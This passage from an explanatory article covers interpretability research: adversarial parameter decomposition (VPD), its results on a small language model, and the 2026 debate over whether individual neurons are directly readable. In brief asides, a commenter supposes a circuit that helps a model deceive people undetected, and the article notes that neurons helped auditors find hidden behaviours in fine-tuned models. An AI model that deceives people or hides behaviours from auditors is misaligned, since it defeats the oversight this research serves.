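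The researchers tested SPD on toy networks, and already knew the correct decomposition for most of them. One network represented five features in two dimensions. SPD had 20 subcomponents available and used five, which pointed in exactly the right directions and were within about 1% of the right size. APD had made its parts about 10% too small. When the researchers added a matrix that passed its two inputs through unchanged, SPD found the two extra subcomponents needed, while APD failed. SPD also handled a three-layer network that had been too difficult for APD.

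Another toy network used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. SPD found 100 subcomponents in the matrix leading into the neurons, one for each function. It found 50 in the matrix leading out of them, and these acted together as a single block. APD had split that second matrix into about 100 parts. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is correct, because its parts reproduced the network's computations more cleanly, but they had not been sure of the answer beforehand. SPD's result also changed when they made the penalty on importance too large. Checking a decomposition of a language model is harder, because nobody has a list of the model's true mechanisms to compare it with.

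### Adversarial parameter decomposition

When the researchers moved on to language models, they found that random masks weren't a strict enough test. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unimportant subcomponents affect one word's score, half of them raising it by 0.01 and half lowering it by 0.01. The effects cancel when all of them are on, and still nearly cancel under random masks, which typically leave an error of about 0.1. But keeping only the ones that raise the score gives an error of 5, and random sampling would almost never find that combination.

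Adversarial parameter decomposition, which the researchers abbreviate to VPD, searches for such combinations. The mask formula is the same, but an optimiser (the adversary) now adjusts $r$ to do as much damage as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial-recon}} = \max_{r}\; D\big(f(x \mid W),\; f(x \mid W'(r))\big)$$

Here $f(x \mid W)$ is the original model's output for an input $x$, $W'(r)$ is the masked weights, and $D$ measures how far the masked model's predictions differ from the original's. The adversary cannot change $g$, so subcomponents with an importance of 1 stay fully on. Training then improves the subcomponents and the importance predictions to withstand the attack. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, they could afterwards find permitted masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

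They also kept the random masks, mainly to stop training from stalling early on. They added a penalty on subcomponents that are important very often, which encourages the method to split any that do two unrelated jobs. A leftover matrix makes the parts add up exactly to the original weights, and training pushes this matrix to be small and safe to remove.

An adversary with complete freedom to choose $r$ would be too harsh a test. Even a sound decomposition may contain small, harmless effects from circuits that the model isn't using, and the adversary could combine them as in the example above. For evaluation, the researchers therefore make it use the same $r$ for every text in a batch, so it has to find faults that affect many inputs.

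### Results on a language model

For their main test, the researchers trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed the 28 million outside its word-embedding table. About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD stayed in use, and an average of 205 mattered for each token.

The researchers measured the model's loss under different masks to check how well it still predicted text. A lower loss means better predictions. They also worked out how much of the original training run would have produced an equally good model.

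| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The roughly 205 subcomponents that VPD marks as important therefore leave out much of what the model learned. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for an SAE with 16 million features that replaced the activations at just one layer of GPT-4. VPD replaced weights in every layer, but the models are so different that the comparison is rough.

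The decomposition was less successful against a long adversarial search for bad masks. After 20 steps of searching, the difference between the masked and original predictions was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 320 steps it was 40, compared with 67 for deleting all the weight matrices. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore wrecks the model. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how resistant a good decomposition needs to be to such searches, but they think theirs should be more resistant.

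They also compared VPD with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input using a long list of sparse features. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the increase in loss. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output. VPD is trained to match the model's final output, and when the researchers trained transcoders to do the same, VPD's overall lead disappeared. The best of these transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for VPD.

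However, those transcoders worked well only in the conditions they were trained for. Those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 3 when given activations containing errors from earlier transcoders, whereas VPD did about equally well in both conditions. VPD had the advantage of more training data, about 13 billion tokens compared with 500 million for the transcoders.

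VPD was also less prone to feature splitting, in which a larger SAE or transcoder breaks one broad feature into several narrow ones. Allowing VPD four times as many subcomponents barely changed the number it used. The researchers had a language model judge whether the texts that activated each subcomponent or feature had something in common. VPD's subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features when the researchers ignored very low importance values. These comparisons test how well each method describes a model, not how well it does the detection and steering tasks for which Goodfire sold Ember.

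### Tracing and editing behaviour

Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, had been difficult to analyze with SAEs and transcoders. A single computation may be spread across its several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of subcomponents that directs attention to recent tokens across several heads. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other subcomponents had little effect.

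They also traced how the model completes "The princess lost" with "her", which it gives a probability of 0.586. One pathway carries information that the princess is female, and another uses the verb "lost" to predict that a pronoun will follow. Removing a single subcomponent from the gender pathway made "his" the most likely word. Another subcomponent in that pathway was active on both female names and scientific text, so the method had not completely separated unrelated uses.

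Six subcomponents were enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the original model's. But this explanation is badly incomplete. When the adversary partly switched on the subcomponents left out, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a larger set of 150 subcomponents, the probability under the same test was 0.443, though the researchers have not tried to explain everything in that set. They suspect that many published explanations of circuits are also incomplete, because they were tested without an adversary.

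The researchers edited a subcomponent that recognises the eyes of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output pattern so that the model would predict the letter "o" next and turn every emoticon into a surprised face. This worked without any retraining. LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With only 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby text but more across the whole dataset.

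Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge they picked an easy case, in which a few subcomponents dealt almost exclusively with emoticons. The edit shows that a subcomponent can be used to make a predictable change, but fine-tuning would have worked better wherever enough examples were available. Manual editing may be more useful when examples are scarce or when an engineer needs to know exactly what changed.

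### Scale and cost

When the researchers announced VPD in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, they described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. They were more cautious in the paper, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, where they expected to need further improvements as they scaled the method up.

One obstacle is the amount of compute the method needs. The network that predicts causal importance takes in the activations entering all 24 weight matrices and outputs a value for every subcomponent. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The researchers expect to need a larger network for larger models, though not necessarily in the same proportion. They suggest that decomposing a model only for a particular kind of text might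 take much less compute. Goodfire has published the code, so other groups can test this.

### Whether the parts are unique

If a model has one true set of mechanisms, a good method should find it on every run. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was 0.48 for the patterns that subcomponents write and 0.52 for those they read. Both scores were well above the 0.13 they measured before training, but ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type. Transcoders trained to match the model's final output scored slightly lower than VPD.

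The researchers have stronger evidence that VPD finds usable parts than that it finds the right ones. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a subcomponent could still help explain or edit a model, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the model's only mechanism for a task.

### Whether transformers are sparse enough

Like SAEs, VPD assumes that only a few parts matter for any one input. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post questioned whether this holds for the most important circuits. For example, a circuit that helps a model deceive people undetected might be active on a large share of tokens after the model's later training. The commenter said that transformers don't seem very sparse, though small ones might still have sparse explanations that people could understand.

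One of the researchers replied that VPD can find parts that are almost always in use. For example, both subcomponents in the pair that directs attention to recent tokens matter on more than 96% of tokens. The researcher accepted that VPD would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. If two circuits were often active, but not always at the same time, VPD should in theory be able to separate them, because doing so should lower the training loss. The researcher did not know whether VPD could do this in practice yet.

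## Why did Goodfire argue in late 2026 that neurons can be read directly?

While some of Goodfire's researchers were splitting up weights, others kept using learned lists of features but changed what a feature could be. In May 2026 Goodfire began a series of posts on "neural geometry", the shapes in which a network arranges related concepts. An SAE gives each feature one direction and one strength. The strength can record how strongly a picture suggests a rabbit, but not whether the model is processing the ears or the face. An SAE would need separate features for the ears and the face, and its list wouldn't show that these features belong together. The block-sparse featurizers that Goodfire introduced in July 2026 give each feature several dimensions, which are active or inactive as a group. The Cognitive Revolution describes a rabbit feature of this kind in a vision model, where the ears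 and the face occupy different places within the feature. In an animation of a walking wolf, the activations inside one feature moved in step with the animal, which suggests that the model tracks the wolf, its parts and its position together.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers often don't need a learned list. His working hypothesis is that most neurons are readable as they are, and that the field turned to SAEs because it misread a few early examples. He had helped produce those examples at OpenAI, and had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail.

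### The early examples

The examples come from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied the connections between its neurons and argued that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in the weights. But one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and became the best-known case of polysemanticity.

Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, and researchers had described it with the wrong concepts. The network would still have to combine this neuron with others to tell a cat from a car, so the new interpretation would explain only part of how the network recognises either.

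Cammarata also went back to the circuit used to introduce superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a car feature that appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network stored the car feature across the dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover it by reading the right combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit that fits the pattern.

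This removes an influential example, but it doesn't show that superposition never happens. Toy networks use it, including the one in Goodfire's SPD experiments that represented five features in two dimensions. The dispute is about whether large networks also use superposition in their neurons.

Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata blames weak tools and an architecture that overloaded the later layers. He retrained the network using some of the designs engineers have since found to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He finds 99–100% of the last-layer neurons in the new version easily interpretable.

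He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. The result is good evidence that this network did not combine concepts arbitrarily, though it depends on Cammarata's judgement of what counts as easily interpretable.

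*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), an earlier study of the same network, is harder to fit with his account. It reports that SAEs revealed curve detectors that were not apparent in single neurons and filled gaps in the known set. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. These results concern the network's early layers, so Cammarata's explanation for its messy later layers does not cover them.

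### Neurons in language models

Two projects in 2023 had made neurons in language models look less interpretable than those in InceptionV1. Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

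Cammarata's newer figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. Since a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, he counts the two signs as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows during training the way a branch sprouts smaller branches. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the letters and the phrase were an arbitrary mixture.

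This explanation is hard to trust because people can invent a link between almost any two concepts. A record of the neuron's growth is better evidence because it can show whether the neuron passed through the intermediate step. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

The 90% figure also depends on how strong an activation must be for Cammarata to count it. A neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines, so an auditor who counts weak activations will find more jobs. An automated tool wrongly gave the Titanic neuron "unrelated" jobs because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting that "boat" would come next. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He regards all these numbers as a rough guide, and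 kept one in the essay because early reviewers wanted a reference point.

Such audits also need a comparison with an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many methods, including probes and SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Their title refers to an experiment in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scans found signs of a response to human emotions. If an auditor could also find "one main job" for many neurons in an untrained model, the 90% figure would mean much less.

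### What readable neurons would mean for SAEs

Superposition was the main reason for training SAEs. If neurons are already readable, an SAE is unnecessary, and it adds reconstruction errors and a dependence on its training text. Goodfire had run into both problems with Ember.

The argument would also weaken the case for building new kinds of network. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* starts from the view that most neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. OpenAI therefore trained models whose neurons each have only a few dozen connections, hoping the models would be easier to understand.

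However, Ember's SAEs read the residual stream, which adds together the outputs of every layer, so each number in it mixes contributions from many neurons. Even if every neuron responded to only one concept, a model could still keep more concepts in the residual stream than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it is distinct from polysemantic neurons, as the title of the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* states. A commenter there suggested that a model's internals may also look incoherent because the researcher doesn't know the concept involved. For example, someone who had never studied thermodynamics might not recognise a direction that tracks entropy.

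### Goodfire's tests on Qwen

Goodfire published more systematic measurements on 10 November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends every token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token.

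Tigges and colleagues classified neurons mainly by what they do in the model's circuits, not by whether the texts that activate them look alike. They traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare extra mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

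To find out how many neurons matter at once, they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model. The loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of these neurons therefore contribute little to a typical prediction, but the test did not measure whether a person can understand the rest. A model can also become substantially less capable when its loss rises only slightly, as happened with the much smaller model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

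The researchers also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because a model told that a neuron concerns Colorado can rule out most passages by topic, without being told whether the neuron also fires on Utah. Goodfire's 2024 test of its SAE labels was harder because it included features with similar labels.

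In the simulation test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, put the estimates in its place and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The estimates repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could repair. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and a simulation could undo at most 0.08 of that, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.058.

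This is stronger evidence than the detection score because it tests whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. But it covers only strong activations, and it measures how well a simulation makes up for removing a single neuron. Errors might build up if researchers replaced thousands of neurons this way.

The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the agents had found something each neuron detects, but they may have missed other things it detects.

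### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had reached a related conclusion in January 2026, nine months before Cammarata's essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they traced circuits, the parts of a language model that produce particular behaviours. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAE features for tracing circuits, but after two changes to the method, circuits made of neurons were as small as those made of SAE features and reproduced the model's behaviour as faithfully. Arora and Wu had also led the *AxBench* comparison, in which SAEs did poorly at steering. Their circuit result means researchers can trace a computation without an SAE, but a small circuit may still contain neurons that are hard to interpret.

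Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme followed on 23 November. Anthropic is a Goodfire shareholder, but the experiments were separate from Goodfire's. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Ember offered, one neuron adds the name "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention John.

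Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This figure does not measure whether a neuron serves unrelated purposes on different occasions. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

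Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), covers practical uses. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs also usually did worse than probes, but neurons need no extra training. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

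### How the results change with size

The sparsity figures in Goodfire's companion paper come from one model. In late November, inneratom-ai, a group posting on LessWrong, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). They measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The three other families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, followed the same pattern.

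| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In larger models, a complete account of any one prediction therefore involves a smaller share of the neurons but a greater number of them. Even with a good description of every neuron, nobody could follow 286,000 of them by hand for each token.

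inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's count left out the shared expert, which the researchers had not touched. Counting it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons in Goodfire's test, not 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

Neurons may be easier to read in mixture-of-experts models for another reason. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the gap widens as the router uses a smaller share of the experts. This may be partly because the router sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model,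 where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. Cammarata, however, reports roughly similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models.

inneratom-ai's results concern how many neurons a model uses, not what those neurons mean. They leave Cammarata's 90% estimate untested, and the group plans a labelling study to check it.

### The objections

The essay drew extravagant praise, and one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. The critics quoted in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* were much less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Tigges and colleagues later published measurements that partly address the complaint that it was a hunch. The measurements do less to address the complaint about the underlying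 problems, because a model's behaviour depends on how its neurons work together.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A researcher could know the main function of most neurons and still understand very little about how a model writes a program or comes to deceive someone.

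Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said his findings were not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

After the companion paper came out, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) raised a different problem. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* praised Goodfire's work but argued that such results depend on the prompts researchers test. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron with one clear function on ordinary text might do something else in those situations, and a small average rise in loss would not reveal it.

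### Neurons and parameter decomposition

Cammarata, like the Goodfire researchers working on weights, wants to study the model's own components and rejects SAEs as a substitute for them. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam expects researchers to use different methods for different parts of the model, with something like block-sparse featurizers for the residual stream and parameter decomposition for attention. He considers the MLP layers fairly sparse and tractable already. Attention has no MLP neurons to read, and VPD has already had some success there.

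Parameter decomposition and reading neurons directly can disagree about the MLP layers. A neuron's contribution to the output matrix is a rank-one matrix, which reads one activation and writes one fixed pattern. Parameter decomposition could therefore produce single neurons as its subcomponents if they were the simplest parts. In one toy network, however, SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into twice as many subcomponents as there were neurons. Reading neurons one at a time would miss some mechanisms in large models if they work like that toy network. If Cammarata is right, though, decomposing their MLP layers should often produce individual neurons.

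Neurons have the practical advantage of being fixed by the architecture, so two researchers who examine the same model start with the same list, whereas repeated runs of VPD produce rather different parts. But the 2.9% rise in loss comes from removing all the weak activations together, which can hide effects that cancel out. An adversary like VPD's would be a stricter test of the claim that most neurons barely matter.
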